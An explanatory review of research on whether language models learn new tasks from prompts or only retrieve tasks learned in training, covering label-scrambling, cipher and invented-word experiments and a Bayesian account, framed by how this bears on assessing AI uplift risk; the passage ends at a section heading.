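# In-context learning versus task retrieval in assessments of AI uplift risk

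## What is the difference between recalling a task and learning one from a prompt?

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. In-context learning is any change in the model's behaviour that comes from examples or text in the user's input, while the model itself stays the same. A user relies on it when they paste in five translated sentences and ask for a sixth, or paste in a forty-page manual and ask for help following it. In either case, the model may have learned something new from the text, or it may only have recognised a task it could already do. The difference matters to people who assess AI risks because some of the manuals a user could paste in concern dangerous subjects.

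A model's weights are the numbers that set how strongly its internal units affect one another. During training, an algorithm adjusts them whenever the model predicts badly, over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. After training, the weights stay fixed and are the same for every user until the developer issues an update. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can produce from its weights alone.

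The prompt is the input a user submits, which may include a question, instructions and whole documents. A demonstration is a worked input-output pair in the prompt, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. The context window is the amount of text the model can take in at one time. Text in the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model retains nothing from it once it has left the window. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likens this weakness to long-term memory loss.

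Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) raised the question of what the prompt contributes in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They tested the model with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as would fit in its context window, typically 10 to 100. On a set of trivia questions, its accuracy rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 71.2% with many. Nobody can work out the answer to a trivia question from other trivia questions, so the demonstrations must mostly have helped the model retrieve facts it already held or put them in the expected form. But GPT-3 could also use a made-up word in a sentence after a single definition, which is hard to explain as recall. Brown and colleagues left the question open. They thought the possibilities ranged from repeating a familiar task to learning a skill entirely afresh, and that GPT-3's place in that range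 might vary from task to task.

### Three prompts about countries

The harmless example below shows both ends of that spectrum and a third case that people easily confuse with both. Each row is a separate prompt. The model sees the pairs, then the name of one more country, and must complete the pair.

| Prompt | Pairs in the prompt | Query | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | France → Paris; Japan → Tokyo; Kenya → Nairobi; Brazil → Brasília | Peru | Lima |
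| Code list | France → velk; Japan → tarno; Kenya → osib; Brazil → dreff; Peru → munt | Peru | munt |
| Hidden rule | France → EF6; Japan → NJ5; Kenya → AK5; Brazil → LB6 | Peru | UP4 |

The word "Lima" doesn't appear in the capitals prompt, and the model can't work it out from the examples about France and Japan. Those examples only show which fact about Peru the user wants. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora et al., 2026) uses a similar prompt that pairs landmarks with countries, where the model has to infer that the user wants the country and not, say, the year of construction. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), which pairs scientists with their countries, the model needs stored knowledge both to see what links Einstein to Germany and Newton to England and to produce the answer for Marie Curie.

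This is task retrieval: using the prompt to identify a task already learned in training, then applying stored knowledge. The term comes from Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, who describe it as "locating and activating a relevant pretrained skill". Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call the same thing task recognition and give it an exact form. A model that relies on retrieval alone needs to see the inputs and the outputs, but not which output belongs to which input:

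*p*(*y* | *x*, {(*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₖ, *y*ₖ)}) = *p*(*y* | *x*, {*x*₁, …, *x*ₖ}, {*y*₁, …, *y*ₖ})

The left side is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to query *x* after seeing *k* demonstrations. The right side is the same probability when the prompt provides the inputs and outputs without their pairing. A prompt with France → Tokyo and Japan → Nairobi would still look like a list of countries and capitals, so pure retrieval would still yield Lima. Swapping the codes in the hidden-rule prompt, however, would make the demonstrations break the rule that produces UP4. Experiments with scrambled labels rely on this difference.

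The code list requires much less, because the model only has to find "Peru" in the prompt and copy what comes after it. This is lookup, which means answering by finding a statement in the supplied text, without having to apply or combine anything. A model could do this even if the word "Peru" had never appeared in its training data.

Only the hidden-rule prompt, of the three, requires learning. Each code consists of the country's last letter, its first letter and the number of letters in its name. The model cannot have learned the code for Peru in training, because the scheme exists only in this example, and the prompt does not give that code either. The model has to infer a rule, or at least something that behaves like one, from four demonstrations and apply it to a new name. Task learning means picking up from the prompt a mapping, rule or procedure that training did not supply.

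A prompt can also convey a rule by stating it. Suppose the prompt instead contained a sentence explaining how to build the codes, and then asked for Peru's. The model could look up the sentence but would still have to apply it, because the sentence does not contain "UP4". Learning a task from documents such as manuals or rulebooks, rather than from input-output examples, is called context learning. It is closer to what a risk assessor would worry about, since dangerous procedures are more likely to reach a model as prose than as input-output pairs.

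A tester can check for recall by asking the same questions without the relevant document (a closed-book test) and then with it (an open-book test). Most models will name the capital of Peru either way. For both sorts of code, they should fail closed-book, barring a lucky guess, and may succeed open-book. This comparison reveals recall but does not distinguish copying from learning. To do that, the tester has to ask a question whose answer the document does not state.

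In *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built tasks around invented words so that models could not rely on what they had learned in training. Some questions asked for a fact stated in the prompt. Others asked the model to work out from demonstrations what a word such as "brindlex" does to numbers, then apply it to new ones. The four models tested had between one and eight billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. With 50 examples in the prompt and no changes to their weights, all four answered all 300 fact questions correctly. On the rule questions, three of them never missed the simplest rule, which turns one number into another, while the smallest got it right about 15% of the time. When the hidden operation was multiplication, scores ranged from about 2% to 66%. A perfect score on looking up facts is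 therefore weak evidence that a model can learn a rule from the same kind of text.

### Cases that fall in between

Real prompts seldom separate recall from learning this cleanly. If "brindlex" means multiplication, the model's task is partly to recognise an old skill under a new name. Even the hidden-rule prompt relies on training, which presumably taught the model what a first letter is and how to count. Pan and colleagues concede that a model which seems to learn a novel mapping may be tracing it back to concepts from its training, which could be called an advanced form of task recognition. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *ICL CIPHERS* that the two mechanisms are not necessarily separate in practice. "New" is best read as describing the rule as a whole rather than its ingredients, since a stricter standard would also rule out almost all human learning.

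A model can also appear to recall an answer when it is copying it from the prompt. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes extractive tasks, where the answer is in the prompt, from abstractive ones, where it is not. Its abstractive group includes both knowledge tasks and algorithmic ones, so the capitals prompt and the hidden-rule prompt would both belong to it. In some supposedly abstractive tasks, the right answer often appeared by chance among the demonstrations. For example, if the task is to name a country's continent and the query is Peru, an earlier demonstration might pair Brazil with "South America". Removing such demonstrations reduced the accuracy of a conventionally trained one-billion-weight model on eleven knowledge tasks from 18.1% to 12.4%, so nearly a third of its apparent success had depended on answers it could copy.

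A closed-book failure is also ambiguous, because the model may not know something or may only be unable to recall it from that kind of prompt. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a very small model on artificial facts about 256 subjects. It learned the facts and could produce them in the format of its training, but scored close to zero when the prompt consisted only of example pairs. After further training on pairs that involved half of the subjects, it could also recall facts about the other half from pairs. The facts were already in the weights, but the model could not recall them from that kind of prompt before the further training.

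It is also unclear what counts as having learned the rule, because the four demonstrations fit more than one. The number in each code could be the number of letters in the name or the number of consonants plus two, since every name in the list has two vowels. Both rules give UP4 for Peru, but for Chad the letter count gives DC4 and the consonant rule gives DC5. A tester who tried only Peru could not tell which rule the model was following.

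In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four models 100 or 200 labelled examples of a concept, defined by which attributes matter and what levels they may take. To avoid this sort of ambiguity, they made sure that the examples fit only one concept. The models often labelled new cases with high accuracy but did badly at stating the concept, typically because they added irrelevant attributes. A correct answer to a new query therefore shows that the model learned something from the prompt, though perhaps not the whole rule, and finding out how much it learned takes a variety of queries.

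### What this has to do with uplift

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the other resources they already have. A model's own score is therefore only one side of the comparison. Bengio and colleagues define an uplift study as one that compares the performance of people who have access to an AI system with a relevant baseline, such as people with the internet but no AI.

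Suppose volunteers have an hour and a rulebook to assign codes to 50 countries under an invented scheme. If they get 30 right on their own and 45 with a model's help, the uplift is 15 countries, even if the model alone would have got all 50 right. If they get 48 right on their own, the uplift can be at most two countries, however capable the model is. The volunteers should have the rulebook both with and without the model, because a user who can paste a document into a prompt already has that document.

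The question for risk assessment is whether a document in the prompt can teach a model a hazardous skill it lacks, or can only bring out what the model learned in training. If a document can teach the skill, the model could help a user carry out a procedure that was not in its training data. If it cannot, a model without the background could do little more than find and quote passages. It is hard to tell these cases apart from a single good answer, because retrieval, lookup and task learning can all produce the same text.

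Three decisions depend on the answer, including what to leave out of the training data. Developers can remove chosen subject matter before they train a model, which is called data filtering. Bengio and colleagues list excluding data on pathogens among the safeguards now in use. How much protection filtering gives depends on whether a user can supply the missing material in the prompt.

The distinction also matters for deciding what to test before release. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. Designers of such tests must decide whether to give the model documents to work from, and which ones.

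The distinction also affects how long a test result stays valid. If prompts only bring out what is already in the weights, a careful result should stay valid until the weights change, but if models can learn from what they read, it could become outdated as soon as someone publishes a better manual.

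## How do experiments separate recalling a task from learning it?

Researchers separate recall from learning by comparing a model's answers to prompts that differ in only one way. Much of this work uses classification, where the prompt might contain 16 labelled film reviews and a new one for the model to label. If the labels are correct, the model could succeed by following them or by relying on what it already knows about film reviews. Researchers therefore change the labels so that the two strategies give different answers. The table shows the answer each strategy would give for a glowing review.

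| Labels in the prompt | Good reviews | Bad reviews | Answer from retrieval alone | Answer from following the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | positive | positive |
| Random | either | either | positive | no consistent answer |
| Flipped | negative | positive | positive | negative |
| Abstract | foo | bar | a guess | foo |

### Scrambling the labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) assigned the labels in the demonstrations at random. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, 16 demonstrations per prompt and six models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters. They tested the two largest models on only six of the datasets. Random labels lowered performance by at most about five percentage points compared with correct ones. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple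 choice.

When there are only two labels, a random one is right half the time, so prompts with random labels still contain some correct pairings. Min and colleagues therefore also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. In three of four combinations of model and task type, these prompts kept between 92% and 100% of the benefit of correct demonstrations. The exception was GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on classification. Its score fell by nearly 10% but stayed above its score with no demonstrations.

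Other parts of the demonstrations mattered more. Swapping the example texts for unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tested. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly from the text. Models given only the texts, or only the labels, scored about the same as models given no demonstrations, or lower. The models seem to have used the examples to identify the kind of text, the possible answers and the layout, then answered from stored knowledge.

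Min and colleagues concluded that if learning means capturing how inputs correspond to labels, the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt. The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because a model that can already tell a good review from a bad one can do well without the labels. Its score is little evidence of how it would do on a task that can't be done without them. The averages also hide some large effects. On a set of sentences from financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

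### Replacing the labels with symbols

Retrieval, as Pan and colleagues define it, does not depend on which label goes with which input, so random labels isolate it. To isolate learning, they made retrieval useless by replacing the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removing any wording that described the task. They noticed that even "0" tended to suggest "negative", so they drew a new assignment of symbols to classes for every prompt. If reviews were labelled 0 or 1, a model that ignored the pairing could not tell which digit meant "positive", except perhaps from how often each appeared. Over many prompts, it should score close to chance.

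The experiments compared correct, random and abstract labels on 16 classification datasets, which covered sentiment, toxicity, topic, stance, and whether one sentence follows from or paraphrases another. The models came from three families, GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion weights), Meta's LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and Meta's OPT (350 million to 66 billion). Each prompt had 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations.

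With random labels, the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by around 10 points with eight demonstrations, and the smallest OPT model beat it by about 5. Larger models and longer prompts did not do noticeably better. With abstract labels, small models did poorly regardless of the number of demonstrations, while large models improved steadily as the number grew. At 32 demonstrations, the largest models scored well above their random-label results. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 demonstrations to do as well with abstract labels as with correct ones, although the largest LLaMA model did not quite catch up.

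This explains much of the earlier result. Min and colleagues mostly used models with 13 billion weights or fewer and 16 demonstrations, conditions in which Pan and colleagues also found only a small gap in scores between correct and random labels. The gap widened with larger models and longer prompts. Scores with abstract labels rose more slowly on the harder task of judging whether one sentence followed from another than on judging sentiment.

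The same contrast appears outside language. *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (2026) compares correct demonstrations with mismatched ones on 100 tasks in each of six kinds of data. Accuracy rises with the number of demonstrations when the pairs are correct and stays much flatter when they are mismatched. The benefit of correct pairing varies by task. It raised the accuracy of ImageGPT-large, an image model, by 66 percentage points on tasks that involve reversing a string of bits, far more than on most other groups of tasks.

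### Contradicting what the model learned in training

Unlike abstract labels, which are merely new to the model, flipped labels conflict with what it learned in training. Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels in the demonstrations but scored the answers against the normal labels. A model that ignored the demonstrations would keep its usual accuracy, and one that followed them and made no other mistakes would score zero.

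The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped. If it had reversed all its usual answers, it would have scored 9.7%, so it followed the new mapping most of the time but not always. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, so the flipped labels disrupted their usual answers without establishing the new mapping. Smaller models in the other families hardly changed their answers.

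Scores near 50% are easy to misread in tests with inverted labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models matched the inverted labels 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another, and describes them as partly following the demonstrations. But with two possible labels, random guessing would match about 50% of the time.

Wei, Lu and colleagues also ran a version of the abstract test, with "foo" and "bar" as labels. Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost a lot. On a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, PaLM with 8 or 62 billion weights scored at about chance, while the 540-billion-weight version scored well above it. Instruction tuning, which is extra training on tasks phrased as instructions, raised the smallest PaLM model's accuracy with "foo" and "bar" by 9.6 points. Yet the tuned models could not get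 below chance on flipped labels, which the untuned ones could. This complicates test design, because the same training made the models look like better learners on one test and worse learners on the other. A flipped-label test measures whether the prompt can override stored knowledge, so a model can fail it because its stored knowledge is strong.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, thought that accuracy was too coarse a measure because it registers only which answer a model ranks highest. They instead recorded the probability that models gave to each answer, for every number of demonstrations up to the longest prompt the models could take. They tested models from the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon families on nine classification tasks.

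By this measure, random labels nearly always hurt performance on tasks the model could do at all. On film reviews, they lowered the largest LLaMA-2 model's average log likelihood for the correct answer by 0.51, a typical drop of about 40% in that answer's probability. A model can lose that much confidence and still answer correctly, which Kossen and colleagues suggest is one reason the original experiment found so little harm. As other possible reasons, they point out that it always used 16 demonstrations, tested mostly small models and included some tasks on which the models barely beat guessing even with correct labels.

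Kossen and colleagues were more sceptical about flipped labels. Their models learned to predict them well above chance but remained less certain than with normal labels, and the gap had stopped narrowing by the time the prompt was full. Telling the models about the flip helped at first but did not close the gap. After equal numbers of normal and flipped examples, predictions leaned towards whichever kind had come last. Kossen and colleagues reject the claim that large models can override what they learned in training, but the two teams' results are closer than that suggests because they used different tests. The other team asked whether accuracy on the original labels fell below chance, while Kossen and colleagues asked whether the old preference disappeared completely. A model such as text-davinci-002, at 22.5% accuracy, would pass the first test but fail the second.

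In their simplest and perhaps most useful experiment, the researchers took private messages between two members of their team and asked models to work out who had written each one. The messages had never been public, so the models could not have learned from training how these two people write. All but one of the models beat chance, and larger ones did better. The models surely had some general idea of writing style, but they had to get the link between a style and a name from the prompt.

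### Disguising the text with a cipher

In nearly all of these experiments, the example texts stay readable. Fang and colleagues argue that this leaves an opening for retrieval, since a model can recognise a pile of film reviews and guess that the task is about sentiment, whatever the labels look like. They kept the labels and disguised the texts instead, by swapping some of the words for others. One of their film reviews, labelled "negative", changes like this:

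| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | been sent back to the tailor for some major alterations |
| Enciphered | been sc Mil Swift the Inch for pen Venezuela Moody |

The replacements look like nonsense but are consistent. "Swift" stands for "to" and "Venezuela" for "major" throughout the prompt, so a later review speaks of "a Venezuela career". If *h* is the ordinary task of turning a review into a label and *c* is the cipher, the model can in principle solve the enciphered task by undoing the cipher and then applying *h*:

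label = *h*(*c*⁻¹(enciphered review))

In the comparison condition, the same words can be replaced, but each occurrence gets a new random substitute. "To" might become "Swift" in one place and "Inch" in another, so there is no inverse mapping *c*⁻¹ to find.

A raw score on the enciphered reviews would mean little, because many words are still readable and a model can get a long way on "disappointed" alone. Those readable words are available in both conditions, however, and so is any stored knowledge they call up. Only the consistency of the substitutions differs, and the prompt is the only place to learn it from. Fang and colleagues therefore treat the gap in accuracy between the two conditions as their measure of learning. These were the gaps, in percentage points, with 20 demonstrations:

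| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Product reviews | 7.6 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 2.2 | 9.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Choosing the noun that fits a blank | 1.8 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

Gemma's result on product reviews shows why the comparison is necessary. It scored 85.0% with the consistent cipher, but it also scored 80.8% when there was no consistent cipher to work out, so the first score alone would overstate its ability to decipher. For Llama, the gap on product reviews grew from 4.7 points with 5 demonstrations to 10.1 with 50. Fang and colleagues also made the task somewhat easier for the models by choosing demonstrations that contained the disguised words in the test question.

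The cipher adds difficulty unrelated to the original task, so a small gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model is a weak learner. More surprisingly, the gap was about the same for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights, whereas learning from abstract labels had improved markedly with size. Either the benefit of scale depends on the kind of learning required, or this test is too noisy or too hard to detect it.

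On the review tasks, a model can also take a shortcut. If "Moody" regularly replaces a word that is common in bad reviews, the model can link "Moody" with "negative" without working out what it stands for. It would still be learning from the prompt, but not deciphering the word. Fang and colleagues have some evidence that Llama did more than this. In its intermediate layers, they found that the model came to favour the substitute over the original word, in places where the original belonged, as a consistent substitution recurred. They found no such trend with random substitutions. They call the trend promising but weak, which seems right.

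### Asking for a combination that the prompt never shows

A cipher guards against retrieval but does not rule out copying. In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues tackle copying directly, with made-up words whose endings depend on size and number. A prompt might define the ending for "small" as *-il*, for "big" as *-or*, for "one" as *-um* and for "many" as *-nak*. It then shows three of the four combinations:

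| | One (*-um*) | Many (*-nak*) |
|---|---|---|
| Small (*-il*) | gib-il-um | vok-il-nak |
| Big (*-or*) | zud-or-um | wug-? |

The right answer for "big many wug" is "wug-or-nak", which the model must assemble from two definitions. The endings change with every prompt, so the model can't rely on a stored answer. If it copies the endings of the nearest example, "big one zud", it will produce "wug-or-um", a specific wrong answer that the tester can watch for.

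Yang and colleagues tested 17 open models with up to 13 billion weights and compared the probabilities each gave to the copied answer and the correct one. Six models clearly preferred the copied answer, eight the correct answer, and three fell in between. Size alone did not determine which answer a model preferred. Pythia-12B, an older research model, gave the copied answer 80% of the two answers' combined probability, while the much smaller but newer Qwen3-1.7B gave it 9%.

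The researchers then blocked the model's access to one part of the prompt as it answered. Pythia-2.8B normally preferred the copied answer but switched to the correct one when it lost access to the conflicting ending in the nearest example. Qwen3-8B normally preferred the correct answer but switched to the copied one when it lost access to the word "many" in the question. This is better evidence than accuracy because it shows which part of the prompt the answer came from.

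The format of the question made a large difference for OLMo-2-7B, which ranked the correct form above three alternatives on 69% of prompts but wrote it unaided on 30%. Most of its other attempts stopped after a single ending, so some of the gap may reflect unfinished answers rather than a lack of understanding. Qwen3-8B always ranked the correct form first and wrote it 93% of the time.

Saved copies of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its training show that the ability developed in stages. Somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens (words and word fragments) into training, the requested word began to influence the answer more than the nearest example did. The model did better than chance at choosing among four answers only after about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it wrote the correct form 15% of the time only after about 3.6 trillion. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have seen no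 progress during the first change.

Further training experiments suggest that the word-ending test and the label tests measure different abilities. Yang and colleagues trained one small model on exercises that required it to use a definition given in the text. Its accuracy with made-up labels rose by 17.6 points on a question-sorting task, but it did not improve on the word-ending test. Training on documents that resembled the word-ending test brought several models close to a perfect score on it, without clearly helping them on other tests of combining rules. Performance on one kind of invented task may therefore be a poor guide to performance on another.

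### Changing the data between the examples and the test

The experiments so far mostly test a model on questions that resemble its demonstrations. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, holds models to a stricter definition, taken from learning theory. Suppose the demonstrations come from a distribution *P*, meaning that some kinds of example are more likely than others. A learner *f* has learned the task only if its error stays low on a test set *E* from any other distribution *Q* over the same kind of input:

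Pr[error(*f*, *E*) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the tolerated error rate and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. One task is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 0s. A model that has learned the rule should correctly classify strings full of 0s even if its demonstrations contained few 0s.

De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks of this type, including searching for a pattern in a string, checking routes through a maze and adding up the balance on a vending machine. Prompts contained up to 100 demonstrations, and each model made around 1.9 million test predictions. Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 demonstrations, far more than the handful that people usually supply. With that many, instructions made of random words worked about as well as real ones, so the models must have got most of their information from the examples.

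The models stayed accurate when the order of the demonstrations or the balance of labels among them changed, but they lost accuracy when the test questions differed from the demonstrations, and the loss grew with the difference. The loss was largest when the prompt told the model to reason step by step or when a model had optimised the instructions automatically, although both methods did well on familiar data. Average accuracy differed by as much as 31% between closely related tasks. In half of the tasks, simple techniques that long predate language models, such as decision trees, beat the models' average.

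De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning but not a robust one, because models pick up regularities in the prompt that need not be the rule itself. This may be too harsh for current systems, since the study tested models from 2023 and 2024 and left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and now dominate among the most capable models. The study's method of testing models on questions unlike the examples holds up better than its numbers, because questions that resemble the examples can't reveal that a model has learned something narrower than the rule.

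### Is relabelling retrieval in disguise?

The main objection to the label experiments, which Pan and colleagues raised against their own, is that a seemingly new mapping may rely on concepts the model learned in training. If so, a model that sorts reviews into "foo" and "bar" would only have to learn from the prompt which name goes with which class, a single yes-or-no fact. Six classes allow 720 assignments, so the model has more to learn from the prompt, but it may still have learned the classes themselves in training.

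Some of the results fit this reading. Pan and colleagues found that abstract labels worked better for sentiment, which models handle easily, than for judging whether one sentence follows from another. This could be because models have to attach the new labels to a distinction they can already draw, but it could equally be because harder tasks are harder to learn. Kossen and colleagues found that models learned arbitrary labels more slowly than normal ones but faster than flipped ones, so stored associations clearly affect how quickly models learn a new mapping.

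Other results are difficult to explain as renaming. The models could not have learned the distinction between the two message-writers in training. Wei, Lu and colleagues also found that large models could classify lists of numbers by an arbitrary linear rule, and it is hard to see what familiar concept "foo" could have stood for there. The cipher and the made-up endings also involve more than renaming, although both still draw on skills from training, telling praise from complaint in one case and joining pieces of words in the other. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu et al., 2025) takes a similar middle position, concluding that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation of the training text but falls short of an independent symbolic algorithm.

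Passing one of these tests therefore shows that the model learned a new mapping, but not necessarily a new skill. This still matters for risk assessment, because if models are good at attaching unfamiliar names to familiar abilities, a document can draw on a skill the model already has even when its terminology is entirely new. Whether a document can teach the model a skill it lacks is a harder question, which sorting reviews into "foo" and "bar" cannot answer.

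## When does a model recall and when does it learn?

The label and cipher experiments suggest that the same model can recall a task when given one prompt and learn a task when given another. In the most influential explanation, recall and learning are the same process. Training gives the model expectations about which tasks are likely, and the demonstrations in a prompt revise them.

### Weighing known tasks against the prompt

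Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) set out this account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. It starts from the fact that the parts of a document are related. Biographies tend to give a person's name, then nationality, then occupation, so a model that predicts such text well has to infer that the text is a biography. A prompt that lists names and nationalities isn't a normal biography, but it is similar enough for the model to recognise the pattern and predict the next nationality.

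If the model knows a list of tasks, it can predict an answer by averaging over them:

*p*(answer | prompt) = Σ *p*(answer | task, prompt) × *p*(task | prompt)

Each task's prediction counts in proportion to *p*(task | prompt), the task's posterior probability. Bayes' rule gives this as

*p*(task | prompt) ∝ *p*(prompt | task) × *p*(task)

Here *p*(task) is the prior, meaning how likely the task was before the model read the prompt, and *p*(prompt | task) measures how well the task fits the prompt.

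Suppose a model knows the ordinary rule for labelling film reviews, and its prior odds favour that rule over the reversed one by 9,999 to 1. Suppose also that, under either rule, 95% of labels follow the rule and 5% are mistakes. A glowing review labelled "negative" is then 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 times likelier under the reversal. Each such example multiplies the odds by 19:

| Flipped examples | Odds | Probability of the reversal |
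|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,999 to 1 for the known rule | 0.01% |
| 1 | 526 to 1 for the known rule | 0.2% |
| 2 | 28 to 1 for the known rule | 3.5% |
| 3 | 1.5 to 1 for the known rule | 41% |
| 4 | 13 to 1 for the reversal | 93% |
| 5 | 248 to 1 for the reversal | 99.6% |

After three examples the model still assigns a somewhat higher probability to the rule it has already learned, but after four it assigns a fairly high probability to the reversal. To an observer this would look like an abrupt switch from recall to learning, although the arithmetic is the same throughout. Even a stronger prior, with odds of a million to one in favour of the learned rule, would delay the switch by only one example.

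But a prior of exactly zero stays zero no matter how many times it is multiplied by 19. If the prior covers just the tasks in the training data, the model can only choose among them, which is pure task retrieval. If the prior gives even a little weight to every possible rule, enough examples can lead the model to a rule that wasn't in its training data. Whether models learn therefore depends on how broad the prior is, which Bayes' rule doesn't settle.

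Xie and colleagues assumed in their proofs that the prompt's task belongs to the family the model already knows. They then trained small models on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five underlying patterns. Accuracy rose with the number and length of examples in the prompt, but more examples did not help when the prompts came from five new patterns. The models had no broad prior to use for these, at least after training on so few patterns. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model could still handle some new tasks by recombining familiar parts, for instance by using a general skill such as copying or reordering on unfamiliar material.

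The Bayesian account is probably not an exact description of language models. A Bayesian learner should be unaffected by the order of interchangeable examples, yet reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40% in Xie and colleagues' own small models. *AutoElicit* (2024) also describes evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which Bayesian learners must satisfy for interchangeable data. Roughly, this property means that a learner's forecast shouldn't drift in a predictable direction when it imagines more data of the kind it already expects. The account still works as an approximation and explains why the strength of a model's stored knowledge affects how many examples it needs.

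### Choosing a familiar task, then adjusting it

The film-review calculation gives the model only two rules to choose between. In Lin and Lee's theory, the model can also modify a rule it knows. Every task in their theory is a linear function, which multiplies the input by fixed amounts, and the tasks in the training data fall into groups of similar functions. Demonstrations change how much weight each group gets, which Lin and Lee call re-weighting, and move the centre of each group towards the function behind the demonstrations, which they call shifting.

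With a single input variable whose average square is 1, the formula for the shifted centre reduces to

*w̃* = (*w* + *k*δ*w**) ÷ (1 + *k*δ)

where *w* is the group's usual multiplier, *w** is the multiplier behind the demonstrations and *k* is the number of demonstrations. The remaining term, δ, is the variation among tasks within a group divided by the noise in the labels. A small δ means that the model has seen many nearly identical versions of a task and is slow to depart from them.

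Suppose half the training tasks multiply by about 2 and half by about −2, δ is 0.05 and the noise has a variance of 1. The prompt's demonstrations multiply by 3. One demonstration, 1 → 3, favours the "times 2" group over the other by around 90,000 to 1, but moves that group's centre only from 2 to 2.05. The centre reaches 2.5 after 20 demonstrations and 2.9 after 180. The model therefore finds the nearest familiar task almost at once and departs from it slowly, or not at all if δ is zero. Lin and Lee call the process task retrieval while re-weighting the groups dominates, and task learning once shifting their centres dominates.

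This can explain why a few examples sometimes make a model worse. GPT-3 correctly guessed the last word of a passage 76.2% of the time with no demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with more. On Lin and Lee's account, the first examples can point to the wrong familiar task, and only later ones provide enough evidence to correct the mistake. They prove that this must happen in their model if the groups are tight enough and the familiar task that best matches the demonstrations leads to worse answers than the model would give with no examples.

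Lin and Lee also give an example from GPT-3.5. They showed it an English question about the colour of apples, the same question in Korean, and then an English question about the colour of bananas. The model should have translated the last question but instead answered it in Korean, saying that bananas are yellow. Xie and colleagues, who also saw the early dip in their small models, explained it differently: they thought the unfamiliar layout of a list of examples might distract the model at first. The GPT-3 scores fit both explanations.

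A test with GPT-4 shows the change from retrieval to learning more directly. The demonstrations followed a "biased addition" rule, whose answers differ from the ordinary sums. Lin and Lee scored GPT-4's answers against both rules:

| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, if ordinary addition is correct | 75.0% | 36.2% | 33.9% | 49.3% | 79.3% | 85.1% |
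| Error rate, if biased addition is correct | 100.0% | 98.3% | 95.9% | 60.5% | 24.4% | 16.8% |

The first two demonstrations made GPT-4 better at ordinary addition, even though they gave the wrong sums. Presumably it inferred from them that the task was addition and recalled how to add. Somewhere between four and eight demonstrations, it switched to the new rule. GPT-3.5, an older model, showed the same shift in its probabilities on a similar prompt from Lin and Lee, in which 1 @ 5 = 7 and 4 @ 4 = 9. When asked for 5 @ 8 after three demonstrations, it assigned a probability of 93% to the ordinary sum, 13, and less than 1% to the correct answer, 14. With 30 more demonstrations, the probability of 14 rose to 66% and that of 13 fell to 12%.

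A model sometimes keeps applying a familiar rule despite many demonstrations of a new one. In one clear example, Lin and Lee gave GPT-4o around 80 demonstrations of powers written in reverse order, so that 4 @ 3 meant 3⁴, or 81. When told to reason step by step about 5 @ 2, it answered 25 (5²) rather than 32 (2⁵). This result comes from a single prompt and a 2024 model.

The theory also predicts that if random labels help only by helping the model retrieve a known task, they should become harmful once there are enough of them for the model to start fitting the noise. Lin and Lee tested five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, with up to 128 examples, and error rates with random labels eventually rose. The earlier finding that random labels do little harm therefore seems to hold only for short prompts.

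### How varied training makes learning possible

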